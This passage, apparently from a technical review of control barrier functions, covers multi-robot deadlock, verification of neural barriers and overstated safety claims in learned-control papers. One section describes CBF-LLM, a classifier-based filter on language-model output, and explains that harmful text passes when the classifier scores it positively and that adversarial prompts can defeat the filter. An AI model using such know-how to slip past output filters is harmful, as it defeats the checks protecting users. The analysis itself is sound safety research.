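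*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) resolves such conflicts by changing the robots' speeds. Each robot builds its own barrier from the points its sensors measure on surrounding objects, without a central controller. A second function detects symmetric encounters from the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity. When the angle indicates a possible deadlock, the method slightly changes one robot's speed so that the robots no longer arrive together. The method is supposed to react to small angles, but the printed formula gives 180° for robots on a collision course and zero for robots moving apart, so the sign of one of the two vectors is probably reversed in the text.

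In simulated doorways and intersections, LIVEPOINT had no collisions or deadlocks and a 100% success rate, while the planning methods used for comparison failed. This is good evidence that breaking the symmetry works in these scenes, but it does not prove that the robots will always reach their goals in other scenes. The formal problem statement requires only that every robot's input be nonzero at all times, which a robot driving in circles would also satisfy.

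*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) comes closer to a general proof. It considers any number of robots crossing a shared zone along straight corridors. A central controller knows all their states and limits their accelerations. Its objective includes a matrix of weights that determines which robot in each pair should yield, without fixing the order in advance.

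The proof assumes that every nominal controller accelerates from rest and that the weights favour one robot over each of the others. When all the robots stand still, their accelerations have no immediate effect on the barrier, because L_g h is proportional to speed. The weights then ensure that at least one robot's optimal acceleration is positive, so the standstill cannot last. Because the program can relax the barrier condition, the designer has to increase the safety distance enough to cover the largest relaxation.

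Rostomyan and colleagues define deadlock as a standstill that occurs before any robot has cleared the zone. With three or more robots, the result therefore does not rule out a standstill after the first has passed. They tested the controller in simulation with two robots and report no success rate over repeated trials. Swapping the weights reversed the robots' crossing order. When the favoured robot broke down 10 m before the centre of the zone, the other went first. If the favoured robot breaks down inside the zone, the other stops at the edge and cannot safely finish its task until the zone clears.

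## What must be checked when the barrier or the model is learned?

The barriers in the earlier examples all had formulas. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, there may be no known formula that works well, and computing the largest safe set on a grid takes too long, so many designers train a neural network to serve as h. The trained network is only a candidate barrier until somebody has verified it.

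### Training a neural barrier

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train their networks in two phases. They draw random states and label each one safe or unsafe. The first phase penalises low values of h at safe states and high values at unsafe ones. The second phase adds a penalty for violating the barrier condition. Apart from some smoothing, this penalty at a sampled state x is max(0, −M(x)), where

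M(x) = L_f h(x) + max over u in U of L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))

is the margin by which the best admissible input meets the condition. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

The training states must be labeled with care, because a state that breaks no requirement now may already make a later violation unavoidable, as with the cart 3 m from the wall. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, simulate full braking from each sampled state and label the state unsafe if the vehicle hits the obstacle. For a point mass in the plane, where they could compute the largest safe set on a grid, the states labeled safe covered 99.28% of that set.

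Some training schemes also use counterexamples. A verifier searches for a state with M(x) < 0, the trainer adds it to the samples, and training resumes. The loop produces a valid barrier only if the last search proves that no such state exists.

An average penalty of zero shows that M ≥ 0 at the samples, but not between them. For the earlier system ẋ = x(1 − x²) + xu with |u| ≤ ¼ and h = 1 − x², α(h) = κh works only if κ ≥ ½. With κ = 0.49, the penalty is zero at all nine states x = −1, −0.75, …, 1, but M is still negative wherever |x| is between about 0.67 and 0.74.

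If M is at least a positive margin m at a sample and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then M ≥ 0 within a distance m/L of that sample. For m = 0.1 and L = 10, each sample covers a radius of 0.01. A grid then needs about 20,000 samples to cover a square with sides of length 2, and about 2 × 10¹⁴ to cover a six-dimensional cube with the same side length.

### A failure confined to the kinks

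Many neural barriers use the ReLU activation function, which maps z to max(0, z). The resulting h is piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet, so it is not continuously differentiable and the standard theorem does not apply. The kinks must be checked even though they have zero volume.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show why that is a mistake. Their example is the system

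ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u, and the candidate b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which a ReLU network with four neurons can represent exactly. The set b ≥ 0 is a diamond with its corners at distance 1 from the origin. It lies inside the constraint set, a disc of radius 3.

Wherever the gradient of b exists, both of its components are 1 or −1, so L_g b is never zero there and a large enough input of the right sign satisfies the barrier condition for any α. But no controller can keep the state in the diamond. Inside it, x₁ is at most 1, so ẋ₂ ≥ 5x₂ − 1. A state starting at (0, 0.3), where b is 0.7, therefore leaves the diamond within about 0.42 time units whatever the input is, because x₂ would pass 1 by then if the state stayed inside.

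The condition fails at the top corner, (0, 1). To keep b from falling, u must be about −5 or lower on the boundary just to the right of the corner, and about 5 or higher just to the left. At the corner itself, x₂ rises at a rate of 5 and any sideways motion lowers b further, so b falls at a rate of at least 5.

Testing any number of randomly drawn states misses this with probability 1. With a realistic input limit such as |u| ≤ 4, the condition also fails on the boundary up to 0.2 to the right of the corner, and random samples near the boundary would eventually detect that. Rounding off the corner would not help, because the topmost point of the rounded set would have L_g b = 0 and L_f b < 0, and with unlimited inputs the failures would again have zero volume.

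Zhang and colleagues derive an exact test to apply at kinks. At each boundary point, some input must give a velocity that does not leave one of the adjoining linear pieces and does not decrease b on that piece. At the top corner, the right-hand piece requires u ≥ 0 to stay on the piece and u ≤ −5 to keep b from decreasing. The left-hand piece requires u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. No input satisfies either pair, so b fails the test.

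Many kinks are harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained another barrier for the same system and report that it passed their verification. Four of its pieces meet at the boundary point (−0.19, 2.91), and L_g b is negative on all four, so a sufficiently negative input works for each. But this barrier cannot be valid either. Within the disc of radius 3, x₁ is at most 3, so x₂ rises from 2.91 at a rate of at least 11.5, and the state leaves the disc within 0.01 time units under any input. Unless the printed system or point contains an error, the verification missed a violation elsewhere.

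### Searching every state for a violation

Verification methods look for a state with h(x) ≥ 0 and M(x) < 0, or for a state in C but outside S. For barriers with kinks, they may check only the boundary. A barrier is verified if the method proves that no violation exists, and refuted if the method finds a definite one. If the method runs out of time or memory, or its bounds are too loose, the barrier remains undecided.

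Satisfiability solvers treat the search for a violation as a logical formula. If the formula contains only polynomials, Z3 can in principle give an exact answer. dReal also handles functions such as sines and exponentials, but it allows a small numerical error. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that is a proof. If it reports a possible violation, the state may only come close to violating the condition, so the result doesn't settle whether the barrier is valid.

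These solvers can be too slow even for networks of moderate size. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on a system with two state variables, dReal took 0.36 seconds for a network with 20 neurons and 1.27 seconds for 32 neurons, but returned no answer within three hours for 64. Z3 did not finish even the 20-neuron network.

Zhang and colleagues instead enumerate the linear pieces. The 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of "on" and "off", but only the pieces that meet the boundary matter. Their method divides the state space into boxes, bounds h on each one, and discards the boxes where h cannot be zero. In the remaining boxes, it determines which neurons can switch and lists the pieces that meet the boundary. This network had 47 such pieces. An optimisation program then searches each piece and each intersection of pieces for a violation. The whole procedure took two seconds.

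Checking the intersections becomes the bottleneck, since n pieces that meet at one point have up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids these checks for systems whose controller is already fixed. The velocity is then a continuous function of the state, so an inequality that holds throughout a piece also holds at its edges, and the kinks need no separate test. This shortcut would expose the problem in the diamond example, because no continuous controller can satisfy both u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5 at the corner.

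The algorithm finds one boundary piece by repeatedly halving a line segment between a safe and an unsafe state. It then moves to the neighbouring boundary pieces, then to their neighbours, and so on. This reaches every boundary piece only if the boundary is connected. For a robot in a room with a pillar, the boundary of C may consist of one part along the walls and another around the pillar, and a search that starts on one part never reaches the other.

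The table shows some of the larger runs, along with two dReal results for comparison.

| Method | State variables | Neurons in each hidden layer | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dReal, run by Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 32 | 1.27 s | Verified |
| dReal, run by Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 64 | Over 3 hours | Undecided |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 512, 512 | 10 minutes | Verified |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 3.9 hours | Verified |
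| Ren and colleagues | 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours | Verified |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours | Verified |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours | Refuted |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems and computers differ. Listing 7,728 pieces took almost all of the 8.6 hours, and finding the violation then took 13 seconds.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained barriers. Their method verified 17 and refuted 7, even though the barriers were trained to satisfy the very conditions that those 7 violated. The method of Zhang and colleagues verified 5 of the same 24 barriers, left 13 undecided and ran out of memory on 6. Those 5 verifications assume that the solver found the true minimum of every nonlinear program.

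A violation can reflect a flaw in the controller being checked rather than in the barrier. Zhang and colleagues used dReal to check a barrier for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, together with a particular nominal controller. The solver found a state where this controller made b fall at a rate of 1.30, although b would have risen with zero input. A safety filter could have chosen a better input there, so the state is not evidence against the barrier.

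### Linear bounds with refinement

Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no linear pieces to enumerate. Vertovec and colleagues therefore bound the barrier condition from above and below. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and treat each one as follows:

1. They enclose each activation function between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the layers, which gives linear bounds on h.
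2. They do the same for the gradient of h. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of terms from the layers, so this step also needs bounds on products.
3. They replace f and g by linear approximations with a guaranteed error bound and combine everything into linear bounds on M.
4. A linear function on a simplex takes its lowest value at a corner. If the lower bound on M is nonnegative at every corner, the condition holds throughout the simplex.
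5. If the upper bounds prove a violation, the barrier is refuted. If neither bound settles the matter, they split the simplex along its longest edge and repeat the procedure on both halves.

Splitting works because the bounds tighten quickly. Suppose a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 3 and 5. Since (a − 1)(b − 3) ≥ 0, the product ab is at least b + 3a − 3. At the midpoint, this bound is 5.5 and the true value is 6. Halving both ranges reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.125 at each new midpoint.

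The method verified all six barriers in the reported tests, which included a cart balancing a pole, a system with four state variables. Verifying the largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds. The slowest run took 36 minutes and examined about 3 million simplices, although its network had only two layers of 64 neurons. dReal also verified two of the networks, but it took 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method. It timed out on two others.

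These proofs cover a bounded box of states, and the verified formula does not require h to be negative at the edge of the box. In one benchmark, the lower edge of the box is at x₂ = −2. There, ẋ₂ = −x₂² + u₂ and u₂ is at most ½, so x₂ decreases at a rate of at least 3.5. If C reaches this edge, no input can keep a state there inside the box, and the proof does not cover what happens outside. To conclude that C is invariant, a designer must also check that trajectories cannot leave C through the edge of the box.

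### Certificates from samples

When a proof is out of reach, designers can estimate how often the condition fails. Suppose N states are drawn independently from a distribution and none violates the condition. If the true probability of a violation were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/N.

With 10,000 samples and no violations, we have 95% confidence that the violation probability is below about 0.03%. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the samples were unrepresentative. The violation probability applies to new states drawn at random from the same distribution, but a controller does not visit states at random and can steer the machine to the same bad state on every run.

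The quadrotor barriers of Bhave and Khound show how much the distribution of test states matters. They trained one barrier on nine summary quantities and another on coordinates measured in the quadrotor's own frame. They tested the barrier condition at states near the boundary of the safe set, first with random rotation rates and then with the rotation rate set to zero, as when hovering.

| Coordinates | Condition holds, random rotation rates | Condition holds, zero rotation rate |
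|---|---|---|
| Nine summary quantities | 99.97% | 69.61% |
| The quadrotor's own frame | 99.98% | 99.06% |

A random draw almost never produces a rotation rate of exactly zero, but a quadrotor's rotation rate is near zero much of the time. The failures in the second column therefore cannot be predicted from the first.

For simpler vehicles, Bhave and Khound draw small boxes at random and use linear bounds to try to prove the condition throughout each box. For the point mass, they succeeded on 99.62% of 1,583 boxes, so with 95% confidence the method can certify at least 99.25% of such boxes. An uncertified box may contain no violation, because the bounds may be too loose. But the condition also failed at 0.044% of individually sampled points, which rules out a proof for the whole region. Bhave and Khound call their result a statistical estimate, not a proof.

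Samples can also yield a proof if the result at each one holds for a neighbourhood around it. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) does this with whole trajectories, which may leave the set as long as they return within a time τ. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the distance between two trajectories under the same input grows by at most a factor of e^(Lτ) over that time. With L = 1 per second and τ = 2 s, a trajectory that returns to a point 0.1 m inside the set shows that trajectories starting within 0.1e^(−2) ≈ 0.014 m of its starting point also return. Finitely many trajectories can cover a bounded set this way.

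A trajectory that leaves the set and returns within τ can still enter the unsafe region while it is outside. Liu and Mallada exclude from the set all states from which every input leads to the unsafe region within τ, and conclude that any trajectory that keeps returning in time is safe. This does not follow, because the trajectory may use an unsafe input even where a safe one exists. Suppose a robot can choose any velocity up to 1 m/s in either direction, the unsafe region is x < 0, the set is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 m, and τ is 0.5 s. No state in the set is excluded, because the robot can always stand still. But it can also drive from x = 0 to −0.1 m and be back within 0.2 s. The argument works if the set excludes every state from which some input could reach the unsafe region within τ, which here means every state within 0.5 m of that region.

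### Moving a barrier to a new map

A proof for one arrangement of obstacles does not cover another. Bhave and Khound avoid retraining by giving the network only quantities relative to a single obstacle, such as the distance to its surface and the closing speed. On a new map, the controller evaluates the same network once per obstacle and imposes one barrier condition for each.

For a check in these relative coordinates z to hold on every map, z and the input u must determine ż. Otherwise, two situations that the network cannot distinguish can develop differently under the same u. For example, suppose an aircraft moves in a vertical plane and its thruster pushes only along the body's upward axis. When it approaches an obstacle from below, it can brake only by cutting its thrust and letting gravity slow it. When it approaches from above, it can brake with whatever thrust remains after supporting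 its weight. A network that receives the distance and speed but not the direction to the obstacle cannot distinguish these cases.

A count made before training can warn of this. The count is the number of state variables plus the number of quantities that describe the obstacle, minus the number of independent symmetries, meaning the shifts and rotations that leave the dynamics unchanged. For the aircraft, this gives 6 + 3 − 2 = 7. The coordinates without the direction contain only six independent quantities, so symmetry does not guarantee that they determine ż. Such coordinates can still be used if the condition holds for every possible value of the missing information, which for the aircraft would mean assuming the weaker braking in all directions.

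Bhave and Khound tested coordinates with and without the direction on fast starts from below, using only the 65 starts from which braking alone would have prevented a collision. The aircraft collided in 16 runs without the direction and in 5 with it. From above, where braking is stronger, the two barriers performed about equally well.

Coordinates in the quadrotor's own frame provide all 12 independent quantities that the count requires, and they determine ż. The transfer theorem then guarantees safety on any map until the state leaves the region where the condition holds. The theorem also assumes that one input can satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once, and it applies only to stationary spheres.

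In simulation, the quadrotor started from rest 576 times across 48 maps and never collided. Besides enforcing the barrier constraint, the controller simulated the next step before applying each input, and one version also simulated 26 steps of braking after it. If the predicted motion left the safe set, the controller switched to another input or to braking. Without these checks, the quadrotor collided in 5 of the 576 runs. With the checks but no barrier constraint, it collided in 10 or 23 of 288 runs, depending on the check. Even with both the constraint and a check, up to 7 runs per test entered the 0.4 m buffer around an obstacle, because the input stayed fixed for 0.05 s at a time.

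In these tests, a conventional high-order barrier with a well-chosen gain and the braking check was just as safe as the learned barrier. But the learned barrier's safe set contained 48 of the fast-moving states from which the quadrotor could still avoid a collision, compared with 27 for the conventional barrier.

### When the model is learned

The dynamics f and g may also come from a neural network trained on recorded motion. Vertovec and colleagues note that their linear bounds also apply to such networks. Verification with learned dynamics proves a result about the learned model, and that result applies to the machine only with a bound on the model's error.

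If the predicted velocity ẋ is off by at most e and the gradient of h has length at most G, then the real ḣ is at most Ge below the computed one. The earlier results for a bounded error in ḣ apply with δ = Ge, so the designer either accepts a breach of up to δ/γ or verifies the condition with δ as an extra margin.

The bound e must hold at every state in C (or in the enlarged set, if the designer accepts a breach) and for every input the filter may apply. An error in g matters more for large inputs because u multiplies it. A low average error on test data does not establish the bound, because the error can still be large in a small region. Such errors are likely near the boundary of C, where the filter mostly intervenes, because people collecting data usually keep the machine away from danger.

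Bounding the model's error requires an assumption about the real dynamics as well as data. Suppose the error is at most 0.01 at every recorded point, and every relevant combination of state and input is within 0.05 of a recorded point. If the error changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, it is at most 0.01 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.21 at all the relevant combinations. The designer can calculate how fast the network's output changes, but has to assume a limit on how fast the machine's real dynamics change, because without one the machine could behave in any way between two measurements.

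### Barrier filters for generated text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) applied the barrier idea to language models in *CBF-LLM*. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the input is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. The function h is the score that a second model, a text classifier, gives to the text, and C contains all texts with a score of zero or more.

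Their system uses Llama 3 to generate text and a RoBERTa model to score it. The filter tests candidate tokens and removes those that would violate the earlier discrete-time condition, h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − β)h(x_k). With β = 0.2 and an initial score of 0.5, the score after ten tokens is at least 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Their follow-up, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), presents the filter as an add-on that works without retraining the language model.

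Text generation avoids several difficulties of physical systems because the effect of appending a token is known exactly and nothing happens between steps. If the initial text is in C and the filter always finds a permitted token, the text stays in C by induction. This argument does not need a control-affine system, a gradient or a Lipschitz controller.

However, the filter may not find a permitted token. Like the cart 3 m from the wall, a text that begins "The worst thing about this hotel was" may still have an acceptable score even though every natural continuation would make it negative. Ending the text there avoids this problem if the filter always permits it and it doesn't lower the score, but it leaves the sentence unfinished.

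Here S is the set of texts that people would accept, which no equation describes, so whether C lies inside S depends on the classifier. If the classifier gives a harmful text a positive score, that text is in C, and the filter can let it through without violating the barrier condition. A classifier trained on complete texts may also misjudge unfinished ones. Measuring the classifier's error rate gives a statistical certificate for texts like those in the test, but people trying to get harmful output will write prompts that are unlike them.

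## Which safety claims in learned-control papers go beyond the theorem?

Papers on learned control usually state the barrier theorem correctly, but their claims about the system they trained or tested tend to go beyond what the theorem proves. Several authors cited below acknowledge this, sometimes in the same paper that makes the stronger claim.

### From a penalty to a guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. A designer can subtract reward whenever an action violates the barrier condition, or add a penalty for violations to a network's training loss. Kim calls the result "safety-informed" but not safe, because training can accept violations in exchange for progress on other goals. For example, *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) scores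 agents with +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the dangerous set. An agent that enters the dangerous set once on its way to the goal therefore scores 9, higher than the 0 given to an agent that stays safe but never arrives.

The method often called MACBF trains a barrier and a controller together and gives every agent a copy of both. Under its safety theorem, no agent ever enters the dangerous set if all agents start with h ≥ 0 and the barrier conditions hold at every relevant state. Training only reduces a loss that adds up violations at sampled states and includes a smaller term that pulls the controller toward the goal, so it does not establish that the conditions hold at every relevant state.

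When the barrier condition fails during operation, a refinement step looks for a change e to the input. Qin and colleagues write that the learned barrier can guide this search in unseen scenarios "to guarantee safety". But the step minimises the violation plus ‖e‖², so it again trades off the violation against the size of the change. If the dynamics are linear in the input, the update rule with its printed settings alternates between e = 0 and e = (L_g h)ᵀ. It therefore removes a violation only if the violation is at most ‖L_g h‖².

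With 1,024 simulated drones in a maze, the safety rate was 0.9956 with refinement and 0.9741 without. This rate is an average over agents and time, so at 0.9956 about 4.5 drones are too close to another at any moment, on average. If each incident lasted 1% of the run, there would be about 450 incidents, counting one for each drone involved. Qin and colleagues state that they "cannot guarantee that the agents are 100% safe", mainly because the conditions may fail at states outside the training samples.

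*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) proves a safety theorem for any number of agents. The theorem requires a function that satisfies the barrier condition at every state, and a neighbour's influence on this function must be exactly zero at the edge of the sensing range. The paper's network weights neighbours with a softmax, which always gives positive weights, so in general the influence there is only close to zero. The paper accurately calls the trained function a candidate.

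Zhang, So and colleagues trained their method with 8 agents, and it achieved a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000. Their measure is stricter than MACBF's because it counts only agents that never collide during the run. Still, at 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents collide at least once. They consider it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify that their method always keeps the system safe. Bhave and Khound point out that neither their paper nor the MACBF paper verified its learned barrier, so the evidence that these barriers transfer to new settings comes from experiments.

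### From clean trials to invariance

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests a safety filter on a deliberately undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios. The policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per run without the filter, depending on the scenario, and had none with it in five 30-second runs per scenario.

Five collision-free runs strongly support the claim that the filter prevents collisions in these scenarios, but they are only weak evidence that collisions cannot happen. If the runs are independent, the results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 45% per run. Counting each run's 600 time steps separately would not help much, because consecutive steps are almost the same situation.

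Zhang, So and colleagues also had six real drones swap positions in 32 trials, with no collisions. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 9% on the probability of a collision per trial. Kim notes that demonstrations often rely on 10 to 100 trials, although no number of successful trials can prove forward invariance.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, plot h staying positive as a robot arm approaches an obstacle, and write that this "confirms" that the solver enforces the barrier condition at every time step. But h can stay positive even when the barrier condition fails, because the condition limits how fast h falls. To confirm the condition even for this one trajectory, they would have to plot ḣ + α(h).

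### Removing the filter after training

A safety filter can also protect a policy during training. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combine such a filter with a term that rewards the policy for proposing inputs that need no correction. They say the policy "internalizes" the safety constraints, "enabling safe deployment without the need for an online safety filter".

The test used a simulated robot whose velocity is the input. The robot had to cross a field of obstacles in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

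| Used in training | Filter kept in the test | Filter removed or never used |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the barrier reward. A likely reason is that the filter corrected the policy's dangerous actions during training, so the policy rarely experienced their consequences. Adding the barrier reward largely solved this problem, but the policy trained with both still failed in 73 of the 1,000 environments without the filter, compared with 10 with it.

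In this test, training with both the filter and the reward did little better than training with the reward alone. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance with 1,000 environments. The gap was larger, 91.7% against 87.6%, when the robot's motion included random disturbances.

The paper's theorem bounds h for a controller that satisfies the barrier condition at every state, apart from an error due to the time step. The filter makes the controller satisfy this condition, but nothing forces the network to do so once the filter is removed. Yang and colleagues also had a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs 0.3 m high without a filter, but they report no success rate for these runs. In their list of contributions, they make the more modest claim that such policies "reduce unsafe actions at deployment", which the table supports.

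*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment and calls this critical to the method. The policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override, but it never has to work without the filter. The filter relies on a learned critic and a learned fallback policy, so any guarantee depends on those two networks.

### What a filter adds in a crowd

Kim compared barrier rewards and filters in a simulated crowd. The robot moves in a plane, its velocity is the input, and it receives a new command every 0.1 s. Kim trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an additional barrier reward, then tested each with and without a filter. Each combination ran for 500 new episodes at every crowd size from 10 to 20 moving obstacles. The results for 20 obstacles were:

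| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| With barrier reward | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Base policy with filter | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| With barrier reward and filter | 90.2% | 9.8% |

The filter reduced the base policy's collisions from 97 to 54, a drop too large to be chance. The reward's effect is less certain. The reward alone reduced collisions from 97 to 78, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors if the episodes are independent, and adding it to the filter prevented only five more collisions than the filter alone. Kim accordingly calls the reward's benefit modest.

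Collisions still occurred with the filter because standing still is not safe in a moving crowd. When several obstacles close in at once, their barrier conditions can conflict. The robot also holds each command for 0.1 s while the obstacles keep moving, and the solver works with finite tolerances. Kim names these causes but does not measure how much each contributes. Logging whether the optimization problem had a solution just before each collision would help separate them.

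### From general dynamics to a passively safe test

A system is passively safe with respect to C if it stays in C when the input is zero. Systems without drift, such as a robot whose velocity is the input or an arm modelled by its joint velocities, have this property for every fixed set. Kim describes a common pattern in which authors state a theorem for general control-affine systems, propose a barrier based on the distance to an obstacle, and then test it only on a model without drift.

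Kim's simulations of the acceleration-controlled robot, described earlier, included a naive constraint that checks only whether the predicted position is clear. Kim also ran 100 random trials per setting with this constraint on two passively safe systems, to show how little such a test can reveal.

| Simulated system | Collisions with the naive constraint | Collisions with the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
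| Robot, velocity as input | 0% | 0% |
| Three-link arm, joint velocities as input | 0% | 0% |
| Robot, acceleration as input | 87–93% | 0–82%, depending on gains and speed limit |

In the first two systems, zero input always satisfies both constraints, so the test cannot show whether the barrier was necessary.

In multi-agent experiments, an earlier version of GCBF+ performed about as well as GCBF+ when the agents' velocity was the input, but much worse for all the other dynamics. During training, the earlier version treated every collision-free state as safe, which is correct for a velocity-controlled agent near a fixed obstacle but not for an agent that needs room to brake.

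Recent robot policies often use such velocity models. Hu and colleagues add a barrier filter to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and claim "mathematically proven strict safety guarantees". In their simpler setting, they model the robot's hand by ṗ = 0.2u, where p is its position and u is the command, and update the command 20 times per second.

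The theorem guarantees that the hand will not hit the obstacle if the system perceives the obstacle accurately and encloses both the hand and the obstacle in ellipsoids. In 1,600 simulated episodes with the full range of hand movements, the filter raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17.1% to 68.9%, but about 500 episodes still had a collision.

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified or badly located obstacles and to parts of the arm that the safety filter does not protect. They also mention overly aggressive filtering of the depth measurements. Before fitting the ellipsoid, the system discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the centre, which removes stray measurements but can also remove part of the obstacle. If the points were spread evenly along a 30 cm rod, this step would cut 3 cm off each end, and the ellipsoid would no longer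 enclose the rod as the theorem requires.

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) extend the protection to the whole arm and the object it holds. They claim "formal guarantees of safety," but only if the perception system never underestimates an obstacle. On the same benchmark, their filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%.

They also model the arm by its joint velocities. As with other reduced-order models, the guarantee carries over to the full machine if the low-level controller tracks the commanded velocities closely enough, so a paper relying on this should report the largest tracking error. Their tests of the real arm with moving obstacles, where zero velocity may no longer be safe, are a fair reply to the objection about passive safety. However, their definition of a barrier puts no limit on the joint velocities, so it does not show that the motors can always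 move the arm out of the way.

Wilkinson and colleagues' result for held objects assumes that the space around the object is clear at the moment of grasping. They acknowledge that an object about to be picked up is already touching something, so the system starts outside the safe set. They rely on the barrier condition to bring it back in.

### What an unproved barrier can support

One could reply that these objections set the wrong standard, because a filter that prevents most collisions is worth having even if nobody can prove that it prevents all of them. Many of the filters above clearly reduce harm. Unproved barriers are also useful in design, since a verifier can check them as candidates. Using them as a reward raised the success rate in Yang and colleagues' test from 51.4% to 91.9%.

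Some learned-control papers state the limits of their safety claims. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) trains a barrier from camera images to keep a robot in situations like those in its training data. The paper states that it has no invariance guarantee "for any particular set" and presents its experiments as a promising first step.

A claim that the filter reduces harm needs evidence from tests. The basic test is to run the same episodes with the filter, without it, and with a simple alternative such as emergency braking. The episodes should resemble the intended use and include deliberate attempts to make the filter fail. To support a claim that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a test needs about 3,000 independent episodes without a collision.

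The results should also show where the filter reduces performance, which an average can hide. Hu and colleagues' filter raised the average task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks. They observe that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy may behave erratically.

### A model safety claim

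Kim recommends stating the set, the domain and whether the claim covers continuous time or only the updates. The cart from the earlier sections is simple enough for a complete example. As before, p is its distance from the wall in metres and v its velocity, negative when it moves toward the wall. The claim is that the cart never hits the wall, whatever its nominal controller commands, under these conditions:

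| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Safe set | p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −0.4p; the cart starts in this set |
| Domain | Straight track with one fixed wall; speed at most 4 m/s in either direction |
| Model | ṗ = v and v̇ = u + d, where the acceleration error d is at most 0.1 m/s² in size |
| Input bounds | u is at most 2 m/s² in size |
| Update rate | Every 0.1 s, with u held constant in between; exact measurements and no delay |
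| Evidence | Proof for this model; brake tests for the bound on d |
| Not claimed | That the cart reaches its destination |

Let ψ = v + 0.4p, so the safe set requires p ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. At each update, the filter picks the admissible input closest to the nominal one that satisfies

u ≥ −0.4v − ψ + 0.142

and keeps the predicted speed at the next update at or below 3.99 m/s. The term 0.142 covers the acceleration error and the motion between updates. The condition demands the most when the cart approaches at 4 m/s from 10 m away. There it requires 1.6 + 0.142 = 1.742 m/s² of braking, which the brakes can deliver. The speed limit never conflicts with it.

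Between updates, the real acceleration is never below −2.1 m/s². If ψ_k is the value of ψ at the last update, then t seconds later

ψ(t) ≥ (1 − t)ψ_k + 0.42t(0.1 − t),

which is nonnegative for the whole 0.1 s. Since ψ ≥ 0 means ṗ ≥ −0.4p, the distance p never becomes negative either. The price is that the cart may travel toward the wall at full speed only when it is at least 10 m away, although it could stop within 4.3 m even with the weakest brakes the model allows.

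The proof covers every command a learned nominal controller could issue, but the bound on d depends on measurements. The claim should therefore also include the loads, track conditions and brake wear that the tests covered.
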